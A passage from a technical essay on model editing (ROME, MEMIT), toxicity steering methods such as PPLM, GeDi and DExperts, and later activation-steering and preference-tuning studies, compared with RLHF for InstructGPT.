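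The key (0, 1) still returns (0, 1) because it doesn't overlap with the edited key. But (0.6, 0.8) partly overlaps with the edited key, so it now returns (1.8, 1.4). An edit can therefore also affect other subjects that the model represents similarly.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME by using it to insert false statements, so that an edit could not succeed just because the model already favored the new answer. They made one edit at a time. The first two columns below give the share of prompts on which the model assigned the new answer a higher probability than the true one. The last column gives the share of prompts about similar subjects on which the true answer still had the higher probability.

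| Model and method | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
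| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model the new statement but damaged related facts, and fine-tuning with limited weight changes failed on paraphrases. ROME mostly avoided both problems. Fifteen volunteers also found ROME's text more consistent with the new facts, but somewhat less fluent, than text from limited fine-tuning.

After a ROME edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. The edit had spread beyond its original wording, but the model had also made up supporting details. ROME edits also work in only one direction, so editing the Space Needle's location does not change the model's answer to a question about Seattle's famous landmark.

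### Ten thousand edits at once

ROME edited one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, October 2022) introduced MEMIT, which inserts many facts together. MEMIT spreads the change over several MLP layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). For each fact, it finds the vector that the last of these layers should produce, then updates the layers in order. In GPT-J, the first layer supplies a sixth of the difference between the current vector and the target, the next supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on.

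At each layer, MEMIT makes this update:

$$\Delta = R K^T\,(C_0 + K K^T)^{-1}$$

The columns of *K* are the keys for all the new facts, *R* is the gap between the desired outputs and the current ones, and *C*₀ represents the old keys. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME forces the new fact to fit exactly, while MEMIT minimizes the squared error over old and new facts together. This compromise lets MEMIT handle a large batch of new facts.

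These are the results for GPT-J after 10,000 false statements. The fluency score falls when a model repeats itself.

| Method | Edited statements | Paraphrases | Similar subjects | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% | 622 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4% | 77.0% | 46.9% | 294 |
| ROME, one edit after another | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% | 590 |
| MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% | 620 |

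Fine-tuning left the model unable to write normal text, and ROME's edits no longer worked. MEMIT did nearly as well on GPT-NeoX. Given 10,000 true facts to insert, MEMIT raised GPT-J's accuracy on them from 26.4% to 96.7% and barely changed its accuracy on unrelated facts. MEMIT took 7.4 hours, compared with 29 minutes for fine-tuning.

### Does it matter where a fact is?

ROME's success seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where GPT-2 stores facts. On average, edits worked best near the layers that tracing had identified. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this also held for individual facts. If it did, and tracing placed one fact at layer 5 and another at layer 17, editing each fact should work best at its own layer.

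They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at several layers. Their measure of success was the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that an edit achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

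ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues repeated the experiment with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more room for tracing to help, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

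This objection applies less to tracing itself than to using it to choose a layer. Hase and colleagues still thought tracing showed where a model carries facts as it reads a sentence, and they credited it with revealing the importance of the subject's last token, where ROME edits work best. They suggested that many layers could store a given fact but only some happen to, so an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured in the ROME paper that any middle MLP layer could store any fact. The new result fits that conjecture, but it also means that a successful edit is poor evidence of where the original fact was stored.

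Later research extended the objection beyond facts. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) searched for the best possible edit at a given location and found that edits at random locations could work as well as aligning the full model. The correlation between tracing and editing success also varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports 0.98 across the layers of one model but 0.33 in another.

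The objection would have been partly good news for an engineer with a list of wrong facts to correct, because she could have skipped tracing each fact and used whichever layer worked best on average.

### Side effects

The original tests covered paraphrases and similar subjects but not the consequences of a fact, such as the Space Needle being in France if it is in Paris. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) reports that the main editing methods often fail to update these related facts.

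Repeated editing causes other damage. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes applying MEMIT to GPT-J one fact at a time. The edits increasingly disturbed other facts as they accumulated, although ROME lost almost three times as many of its earlier edits as MEMIT did. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) raises the same concern about skills unrelated to the edited facts.

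Some tests had also overstated how reliable editing was. When a new answer was several tokens long, evaluators often fed the model the correct earlier tokens while it produced the later ones, whereas in ordinary use a model has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reports that every method did worse when the model had to generate the whole answer itself.

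Making many edits in one large batch remains easier than making them one after another. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), batch editing still worked after 10,000 edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, while existing sequential methods performed far worse. The paper proposes a sequential method that gives exactly the same result as batch editing.

### Repairing a production model

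| Work | Published | Largest model | GPT-3 is larger by | InstructGPT on the API (January 2022) | First Claude (trained by summer 2022, released March 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation analysis | April 2020 | 1.5 billion | 110 times | Before | Before training |
| Key-value memories | December 2020 | 247 million | 700 times | Before | Before training |
| Knowledge neurons | April 2021 | 110 million | 1,600 times | Before | Before training |
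| Causal tracing and ROME | February 2022 | 20 billion (traced), 6 billion (edited) | 9 and 29 times | Weeks after | Before training |
| MEMIT | October 2022 | 20 billion | 9 times | After | After training, before release |

(The ROME paper's current text cites MEMIT, so some of its results may be later than February 2022.)

OpenAI had enough compute to trace facts in GPT-3. With ten-token prompts and ten noise samples for each, restoring every vector in turn takes about 9,600 runs per fact. Tracing 1,000 facts would take roughly 0.4 petaflop/s-days, less than 1% of the compute used in OpenAI's RLHF run.

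Editing would have been most useful for correcting a list of known errors. OpenAI could in principle have used MEMIT to update a few thousand outdated facts in ChatGPT in the weeks before its release. But someone would have had to find the errors and write each correction as a subject, a relation and an object. In GPT-J, 10,000 edits also lowered the score on similar subjects from 83.5% to 73.7%, so the edits could have introduced new errors that OpenAI didn't know about. Both Meng papers edited pretrained models, so they don't show whether the edits would survive later RLHF.

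OpenAI used RLHF for a different purpose, which was to change how GPT-3 responded to almost any request, including requests that no labeler had seen. Correcting ten thousand facts would not have fixed InstructGPT's evasive answer about the pumpkin or its habit of accepting false premises. The evasive answer did not contain a wrong fact about pumpkins, and the habit was not tied to a single subject whose key an engineer could edit.

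The reward model was a more suitable target for mediation analysis. It was the same size as GPT-J, a fault in it affected everything the assistant learned, and OpenAI's team already knew of the method. By April 2021 an engineer could have scored pairs of responses that differed only in a pronoun, found the neurons responsible for any difference in score, and set their values to zero as Dai and colleagues had done. She could then have checked whether the scores had become more equal and whether the model still predicted labelers' choices. However, adding balanced comparisons to the training data would have been simpler and would not have required finding the neurons.

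## Steering and detoxification before 2023

RLHF changes a model's weights, which affects its writing in every conversation. From 2019, other researchers tried to get some of the same benefits by steering, which leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the model's activations or next-token probabilities as it writes. They often tested whether steering reduced toxicity (insults, threats and other abusive language), which OpenAI also wanted to reduce in InstructGPT.

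### Measuring toxicity

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan et al., 2020) introduced the standard test for toxic text from language models. It uses about 100,000 sentences from web pages, about 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, each cut in half. A model continues the first half with up to 20 tokens. The Perspective API, a commercial classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia and news sites, estimates the probability that the continuation is toxic.

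A model can write acceptable text many times before it produces an insult, so the test samples 25 continuations *y* for each prompt *x* and looks at the worst. With *s* as the Perspective score, the two measures are:

$$\text{expected maximum toxicity} = E_x\Big[\max_{i\le 25} s(y_i)\Big], \qquad \text{toxicity probability} = P\Big(\max_{i\le 25} s(y_i)\ge 0.5\Big)$$

If 24 of a prompt's continuations score 0.1 and one scores 0.8, the prompt's maximum is 0.8 and it counts as having produced toxic text. On non-toxic prompts, GPT-3 had an expected maximum of 0.52 and a toxicity probability of 50%. The 50% is the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, not the share of replies that were toxic. A prompt would reach it if each continuation had a 2.7% chance of being toxic. Even that rate is high for a product. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a large Google model tested on the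 same prompts, warns that one toxic suggestion in 100 would probably be very problematic for applications.

The classifier is an imperfect judge. When Gehman and colleagues rated 100 of GPT-2's continuations themselves, they agreed with it on 80%.

### Steering through activations

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, used a small classifier to steer GPT-2. Their method, PPLM, changes the keys and values that the attention heads have computed for earlier tokens. Later tokens get all their information about the preceding text from these vectors, which the paper groups together as *H*. For each new token, PPLM takes these steps:

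1. Run the model on the text so far, and use the classifier to estimate the probability *p(a|x)* that the passage has the desired attribute *a*.
2. Compute the gradient of the logarithm of that probability with respect to the keys and values, and move them a small step in that direction:

$$\Delta H \leftarrow \Delta H + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_{\Delta H}\log p(a\mid H+\Delta H)}{\lVert\nabla_{\Delta H}\log p(a\mid H+\Delta H)\rVert^{\gamma}}$$

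3. Repeat the update 3 to 10 times. Each update also includes a KL penalty for moving away from the model's original predictions.
4. Run the model with the altered keys and values, and blend the new next-token probabilities with the original ones, giving the new ones most of the weight.
5. Sample a token, add it to the text and start again.

The KL penalty has the same purpose as in RLHF. Without it, the text soon turns into nonsense that the classifier scores highly. The classifier can have only about 1,000 parameters per attribute because its inputs are vectors that GPT-2 has already computed.

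To reduce toxicity, Dathathri and colleagues trained a classifier on toxic comments and shifted the language model's activations in the direction that lowered the classifier's toxicity score. When the prompts were strings of tokens designed to provoke racist text, the share of toxic samples fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. The results were less clear for ordinary prompts that named an ethnic or religious group. The share fell from 10% to 6% for one group and from 12% to 4% for another, but rose from 8% to 10% for a third.

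"Plug and Play Language Models" also compared its steering method, PPLM, with RLHF, using a GPT-2 that Ziegler and colleagues had trained to write positive text. Human raters found the intended sentiment in 84.4% of PPLM's samples and 13.3% of the RLHF model's. However, a separate classifier rated 77.8% of the RLHF samples as positive, so the raters may have applied a stricter standard. PPLM also had an advantage because it generated several samples and kept the one its own classifier scored highest. Across positive and negative targets, its accuracy was 73.7% with this selection and 39.6% without it. The comparison doesn't establish that steering was better than RLHF, but steering was at least a serious competitor for a narrow goal in 2019.

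PPLM was too slow for a chatbot. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) reported that PPLM took 3.1 seconds per token on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, compared with 0.06 seconds without steering. At those speeds, a 200-token reply would take more than ten minutes instead of 12 seconds.

Null-space projection needs much less computation. It is the repeated deletion of directions that Elazar and colleagues had used on BERT, and it comes from *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020). The deletions combine into a single matrix *P*. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models*, applied such a matrix during text generation to reduce bias about gender and religion. If *f(c)* is the model's final vector for the text so far and *e(w)* is the output vector for word *w*, the new probabilities are:

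$$\hat{p}(w\mid c) = \frac{\exp\big(e(w)^T P f(c)\big)}{\sum_{w'}\exp\big(e(w')^T P f(c)\big)}$$

Suppose the text is "The man performing surgery is a" and *f(c)* is (1, 1), where the first number encodes "man" and the second encodes "surgery". The invented output vectors are (1, 2) for "doctor", (−1, 2) for "nurse" and (1, 0) for "waiter". Their scores are 3, 1 and 1, so "doctor" is about seven times as likely as "nurse". If *P* deletes the first number, the scores become 2, 2 and 0. "Doctor" and "nurse" are then equally likely, and both are still more likely than "waiter" because *P* leaves the number for "surgery" unchanged.

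A real model doesn't separate the two associations so neatly, and deleting many directions can remove useful information. Liang and colleagues therefore looked for the words most sensitive to bias and aimed the correction at those. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* reports that one well-chosen projection hides gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method, while disturbing other information less. It appeared in December 2022, after ChatGPT.

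In 2022 Geva and colleagues, who had earlier described MLP layers as key-value memories, used these layers to steer GPT-2. They reduced its toxicity by raising the activations of a few neurons whose value vectors promoted harmless words. This method depended more directly on interpretability than the others in this section, because someone first had to identify which words the value vectors promoted and then choose among the vectors.

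In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) used gradient descent to find, for each target sentence, a single vector that made the smallest GPT-2 write that sentence when added to its activations. Adding a vector of 768 numbers at a middle layer reproduced sentences almost perfectly, with BLEU scores above 99 out of 100. Vectors added at the embedding layer scored only 34, and those added just before the output scored 7.

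They then averaged the vectors of 100 positive and 100 negative restaurant reviews, and used the difference to change a sentence's sentiment:

$$\hat{z} = z + \lambda\,(\bar{z}_{\text{target}} - \bar{z}_{\text{source}})$$

With λ = 2, the method changed "the taste is excellent!" to "the taste is unpleasant", but with λ = 1.5 the model repeated "bitter taste is bitter". The method could not have steered new replies in a product, because it rewrites existing sentences and needs a separate search to find the vector for each one. Activation steering without that search came in 2023.

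### Steering through output probabilities

The remaining methods work only on the model's next-token probabilities. Krause and colleagues' method, GeDi, uses a small language model trained to write in two modes, such as toxic and non-toxic. Comparing the two modes gives the probability that the text would be non-toxic after each possible next token. In simplified form, with equal prior probabilities, this is:

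$$P(\text{non-toxic}\mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{P(x_{1:t}\mid \text{non-toxic})}{P(x_{1:t}\mid \text{non-toxic}) + P(x_{1:t}\mid \text{toxic})}$$

GeDi steers a large language model with a small one that runs in a non-toxic mode and a toxic mode. If the small model gives a first word a probability of 2% in the non-toxic mode and 8% in the toxic mode, GeDi estimates a 20% chance that the word is non-toxic. It multiplies the large model's probability for each token by that token's estimate raised to a power, which strongly suppresses words that are likely to be toxic. An ordinary classifier would have to run once for each of tens of thousands of candidate tokens, but GeDi needs only two runs of the small model. Human raters scored the toxicity of GPT-2 XL's text from 1 (not toxic) to 3 (toxic), and the average was 1.45 without GeDi and 1.17 with it. They also rated the quality of the steered text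 slightly higher.

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used two small models instead. They fine-tuned an "expert" on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" on toxic ones. At each step, the method adds the difference between their scores, *z⁺* and *z⁻*, to the large model's scores *z*:

$$\tilde{P}(x_t\mid x_{<t}) = \text{softmax}\big(z + \alpha\,(z^+ - z^-)\big)$$

Take the prompt "My boss is", an invented vocabulary of three tokens and α = 2, the value that Liu and colleagues used for toxicity:

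| Token | Large model | Expert | Anti-expert | New score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kind | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 21.2% | 66.5% |
| late | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 21.2% | 24.5% |
| stupid | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 57.6% | 9.0% |

The expert and anti-expert give "late" the same score, so its final score doesn't change. Both small models were trained on online comments, so the subtraction also cancels much of what comments have in common. Before the adjustment, DExperts discards tokens to which the large model assigns very low probability, which keeps the small models from introducing words that don't fit.

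DExperts needed only about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training on one processor to match GeDi. It also worked on Ada, a version of GPT-3 that Liu and colleagues could access only through OpenAI's API. They lowered the toxicity probability from 51.5% to 11.1% by reweighting the 100 most likely tokens, which the API returned at each step. OpenAI could therefore have used the method on a commercial model without examining the model's internals.

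Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, needed neither a second model nor training data. They ran the same model twice, once on the normal prompt and once with a prefix such as "The following text contains a threat". If the prefix makes a word more likely, the method lowers that word's probability in the normal text:

$$\tilde{p}(w\mid x) \propto p(w\mid x)\,e^{\lambda\Delta}, \qquad \Delta = \min\big(0,\ p(w\mid x) - p(w\mid \text{prefix},x)\big)$$

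If the prefix raises a word's probability from 2% to 6%, Δ is −0.04, and with λ = 50 the word keeps about 14% of its original weight. Directly instructing the model to avoid threats might have worked badly, because language models of the time often handled negation poorly.

The method depends on the model's ability to recognize the attribute. To test this, Schick and colleagues asked models yes/no questions about whether a text contained a threat, an insult or another such attribute. GPT-2 XL's answers matched the Perspective API's 72.7% of the time, and an 11-billion-parameter model's answers matched 87.3% of the time. The smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance.

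### What steering achieved and what it cost

The first five rows below come from Liu and colleagues' tests of GPT-2 Large on non-toxic prompts. The toxicity column gives the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. "Further training" means continuing to train GPT-2 on the least toxic 2% of a collection of web pages, which is a simple form of fine-tuning, not steering.

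| Method | Model steered | Toxicity before | Toxicity after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 774 million | 52.0% | 51.8% | 25.5 | 32.6 | 270 times |
| GeDi | 774 million | 52.0% | 21.7% | 25.5 | 60.0 | 2.9 times |
| DExperts, small helpers | 774 million | 52.0% | 11.8% | 25.5 | 38.2 | 2.0 times |
| DExperts, large helpers | 774 million | 52.0% | 12.8% | 25.5 | 32.4 | 3.6 times |
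| Further training | 774 million | 52.0% | 36.0% | 25.5 | 31.2 | None |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 100 | 1.5 billion | 61.1% | 29.5% | 17.5 | 21.4 | About 7 times |

The last row comes from a different test and isn't comparable with the others. Schick and colleagues used 1,225 prompts that had drawn highly toxic text from every standard model tried. Their perplexity measures how well the steered model predicts Wikipedia articles, while in the other rows it measures how unlikely the steered text is under a larger GPT-2. The slowdown for self-debiasing is estimated from the one extra run the method needs for each of the six suppressed attributes. Liang and colleagues worked on social bias, and Subramani and colleagues tested sentiment, so neither appears in the table.

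PPLM's failure here is surprising, because Gehman and colleagues had found it the most effective method they tried. In their test, it lowered the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 48% to 17%. But PPLM was so slow that they sampled only ten continuations per prompt, compared with 25 for the other methods. If every prompt carried the same risk, the smaller sample alone would lower 48% to about 23%. Prompts vary, so the effect of the smaller sample was probably weaker. PPLM may have helped in that test, but by less than its score suggests. The two teams also used different sizes of GPT-2, and Liu and colleagues had to retrain the classifier for theirs.

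DExperts has the best results in the table, but its advantage over unsteered GPT-2 was smaller when people compared single continuations. They rated the DExperts text less toxic only 10% more often than they rated the GPT-2 text less toxic, and found the two equally fluent. Most continuations of a harmless prompt are harmless, so a modest gap is unsurprising. The Perspective API's scores may also be biased toward DExperts, because the expert and anti-expert were trained on comments released by Jigsaw, the Google unit behind the API.

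The most effective method didn't use the large model's activations, so a laboratory that wanted less toxic text in 2021 had little reason to choose a method based on interpretability.

### Side effects on minority groups

Toxicity classifiers tend to overestimate the toxicity of text that mentions a minority group or uses African American English. Gehman and colleagues attributed this partly to the classifiers' reliance on particular words. Liu and Avci had encountered the same problem in 2019. Steering with such a classifier, or with training data that has the same bias, makes the model avoid harmless words.

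DExperts amplifies this kind of error. Suppose the anti-expert is four times as likely as the expert to write "gay", because the word is common in abusive comments. With α = 2, the method divides the word's odds relative to a neutral word by 16, even when the user has asked about gay history. The toxicity score improves, and the standard test does not measure this loss.

Two studies from 2021, by Xu and colleagues and by Welbl and colleagues, found that detoxified models became worse at handling text about minority groups and text in their dialects. Ouyang and colleagues cited both when they warned about the side effects of changing a model's behavior, and traced the problem to "prejudicial correlations in the training data". OpenAI's team knew of this risk before InstructGPT shipped.

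Simpler filters had similar problems. One common list of 403 banned words included "sex" and "nudity", which a model needs to discuss health or art. Schick and colleagues found that banning the whole list reduced unwanted text about as much as a mild version of their own method, but prevented the model from using the words in any context.

The study also shows that the scores can differ widely from human judgment. In 100 unsteered continuations, the Perspective API found each of six faults an average of 43.8% of the time, while human raters found them 25.2% of the time. The API gave one passage a 76% probability of being a threat, apparently because it contained the phrase "big shot". The raters still confirmed that steering helped, as their average fell by half to 12.7%. A laboratory could have used the API to compare methods, but would have needed human ratings to know how often its model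 was offensive.

### InstructGPT on the same prompts

OpenAI tested InstructGPT on RealToxicityPrompts. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when both were instructed to be safe and respectful, but had no advantage without the instruction. Human ratings of continuations for 1,729 prompts showed the same pattern. When the instruction asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3.

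RLHF had made the model better at following instructions, including instructions about toxicity. This result is consistent with what the reward model learned, because Ouyang and colleagues had told labelers to put helpfulness first during training. DExperts cut the toxicity probability by about three-quarters without any instruction. The figures are not directly comparable, because OpenAI used a 175-billion-parameter model and a larger share of toxic prompts. But steering had the stronger published results for reducing toxicity specifically.

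The supervised model, which OpenAI trained only on demonstrations, was the least toxic of the three that labelers rated. Its text also fit the prompts worst, and labelers liked it least. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it wrote very short or broken continuations. A model with a low toxicity score can therefore be less useful.

InstructGPT also showed no less social bias than GPT-3. One of the tests used CrowS-Pairs, a dataset of sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotyped than the other. Self-debiasing had lowered the share of these pairs in which RoBERTa preferred the more stereotyped sentence from 65.5% to 58.8%, where 50% would mean no preference. RoBERTa is a much smaller model that fills in missing words, and OpenAI scored the pairs differently, so self-debiasing might not have had the same effect on GPT-3.

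### Why laboratories chose fine-tuning

Ouyang and colleagues did not report a comparison between InstructGPT and a steered GPT-3, or explain why they preferred fine-tuning. Some of their reasons are clear from the aims they described, and others are inferred from the costs.

The best documented reason OpenAI used RLHF rather than steering is that it wanted a model that could follow many kinds of written instruction, and 57% of its customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming. Each steering method needed a named attribute, defined by a classifier, examples or a description. Toxicity and sentiment can be defined this way, but a good answer needs many qualities, which vary with the request.

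OpenAI also had a documented reason not to suppress toxicity everywhere, since Ouyang and colleagues had noted that toxic text can be useful, for example for training a classifier to detect it. They left it to later work to decide when a model should refuse. Steering could have handled such cases too, because a customer can switch it off. Schick and colleagues gave the example of a crime novelist who needs violent language but wants to avoid other faults.

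The cost of serving the model is an inferred reason for a laboratory to reject these methods, and it would explain rejecting PPLM but not DExperts. At the slowdown that Krause and colleagues measured, PPLM would have required about 50 times as much computing time for each reply. DExperts can use small helper models with a large model, and two helpers of 774 million parameters would have added less than 1% to GPT-3's computation. Null-space projection would have added even less, since it only multiplies one vector by a matrix for each token.

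Liu and colleagues developed DExperts partly because fine-tuning large models was becoming too expensive for most researchers. OpenAI could pay for fine-tuning, so it could change the weights once and then serve the model at its normal speed.

The convenience of shipping a single model probably mattered too, although this is also an inference. A steered product has several parts, and engineers would have to test each strength setting and each combination of attributes. A fine-tuned model needs no extra software when it runs, and customers can use it exactly as they used GPT-3. But OpenAI did run a second model for safety when it released ChatGPT with a separate moderation classifier.

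DExperts might even have provided some of RLHF's breadth. OpenAI could have used its 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT as the expert and the original GPT-3 of the same size as the anti-expert, then added the difference between their scores to the scores of the full GPT-3. Running the two small models would have added about 1.5% to the computation. Liu and colleagues had tested only toxicity, sentiment and a little rewriting, so there was no evidence that this would work for following instructions. OpenAI would still have needed RLHF to train the small InstructGPT.

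Developers could also have combined steering with RLHF, as Ouyang and colleagues suggested. GeDi, self-debiasing and DExperts all appeared between September 2020 and May 2021, early enough to be used in either InstructGPT or the first Claude. Developers could have applied one of these methods at run time, or used it before training to generate less toxic examples for labelers to compare. The second option would not have slowed the finished assistant, and labelers could have rejected steered text that avoided a subject for no good reason.

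## Later experiments that test what the old tools could have done

Experiments published since 2023 offer indirect evidence about what was possible in 2022. Some succeeded using only methods and models that existed by then, so a laboratory could have had the same results at the time, while others depended on later inventions.

### Steering with differences of activations

Before 2023, steering a model through its activations took a lot of computation. PPLM needed several gradient steps for every token, and Subramani and colleagues had to search for a separate vector for every sentence. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, avoided both. They wrote two short prompts that differ in one property, such as "Love" and "Hate", ran the model once on each, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. While the model read a user's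 prompt, they added the difference to its activations *h* at one layer:

$$h \leftarrow h + c\,(h_{\text{Love}} - h_{\text{Hate}})$$

The number *c* sets the strength. The method needs no gradients, training or labeled data. On GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, applying a vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of texts that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%.

Reducing toxicity was harder. On prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the method lowered the average toxicity of OPT, an open 6.7-billion-parameter model from 2022, from 0.134 to 0.112, but it also made the text less fluent and less relevant to the prompt. A laboratory could have obtained this result before ChatGPT, but it would have had little reason to prefer the method to DExperts, which had reduced toxicity much more without changing the steered model's activations.

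*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) used similar vectors to make a model more truthful. The team ran TruthfulQA questions, with answers labeled true or false, through LLaMA-7B and trained a linear probe on the output of each attention head. The best head's probe classified 83.3% of held-out answers correctly, compared with about 56% for always guessing "false".

They then chose the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. For each head they computed a direction θ from the average activation on false answers to the average on true ones, and the standard deviation σ of the activations along it. For every new token, they shifted the head's output:

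$$\text{output} \leftarrow \text{output} + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

The shift is the same for every token, so an engineer can build it into the model's weights, and the steered model runs at normal speed. The table compares methods that used 5% of the TruthfulQA questions. The score combines how often answers are true with how often they are informative.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B alone | 30.5% |
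| Supervised fine-tuning | 36.1% |
| Inference-time intervention | 43.5% |
| Example answers in the prompt | 49.5% |
| Examples and intervention together | 51.4% |

The intervention beat fine-tuning but did worse than putting examples in the prompt, which any GPT-3 customer could do in 2020. The intervention helped more on Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, raising its score from 32.5% to 65.1%.

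Random directions barely changed LLaMA's TruthfulQA score, so disturbing the network in general did not cause the improvement. The directions the probes found also raised accuracy on three other question sets, by 1.5 to 4.7 points. This suggests that the probes had found something broader than the style of TruthfulQA's answers, though the effect outside that test was small.

OpenAI could have run this experiment in 2021. LLaMA dates from February 2023, but OpenAI had GPT-3 models of the same size and was already using TruthfulQA to evaluate InstructGPT. The result might not have suited its product, though, because stronger steering made LLaMA reply "I have no comment" more often, and InstructGPT already hedged too much.

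### How preference tuning lowers toxicity

Yuntao Bai and colleagues had worried that their training might align models only "on the surface". In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied what such training changes inside a model. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), a 2023 method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Their other tools were older: a linear probe, the logit lens, PPLM, and Geva and colleagues' technique for reading which words an MLP neuron promotes.

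The team trained a probe to recognize toxic comments from the activations of GPT-2 medium, a model with 355 million parameters. They then looked for neurons whose value vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe, and found that many of these vectors promoted insults and swear words. Subtracting one such vector from the last layer lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, and subtracting the probe's own direction lowered it to 0.245.

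To train GPT-2 with DPO, Lee and colleagues paired its ordinary continuations of Wikipedia sentences with toxic ones generated using PPLM. Training lowered the toxicity score to 0.208 but hardly changed the weights. The neurons that promoted insults still did so when active, but small changes across earlier layers had shifted the residual stream so that it activated them less. When the researchers multiplied the key vectors of seven of these neurons by ten, the score rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before training.

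This supports the worry about surface alignment, at least for one small model. A lab could have run a similar study in 2022 on a GPT-2 trained with PPO. The practical lesson would have been to test whether further changes to an assistant could restore behavior that RLHF had suppressed.

But the explanation was incomplete. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), which Andrew Lee co-wrote, the researchers set the toxic neurons of an untuned model to their post-DPO activations and changed nothing else. If those neurons fully explained the effect, toxicity should have fallen about as far as it does with DPO, but it did not.

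| Model | Share of DPO's effect from the 256 most toxic neurons |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 23.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.5% |

The rest came from small shifts across very many neurons, including many that push the output away from toxicity. An engineer who relied on the first explanation and monitored only the toxic neurons would have missed most of what training had done. The first study had also used the model in which the toxic neurons matter most.

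### Simple directions and sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders became the leading interpretability method after 2022, and by 2025 several groups were testing whether they beat simpler tools. An autoencoder of this kind turns an activation vector *x* into a much longer list of features *z*, most of them zero, and rebuilds the vector from them:

$$z = f(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

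Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes the number of active features. Nobody has to choose the features in advance, which is the main advantage over a probe.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared these autoencoders with older methods on two of Google's Gemma 2 models. For each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, a language model wrote passages that contained the concept. The test set also included misleading passages that used related words in another sense. The simplest method took the average activation on passages with the concept and subtracted the average on passages without it:

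$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}$$

If the averages are (3, 2) and (1, 1), then *v* is their difference, (2, 1). To detect the concept, a researcher takes the dot product of *v* with a new activation vector, so (3, 1) scores 7 and (1, 1) scores 3. To steer the model, she adds a multiple of *v* to its activations.

The steering score combines ratings for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. It runs from 0 to 2 and is zero if any rating is zero.

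| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts only | 0.914 | – |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.426 | – |

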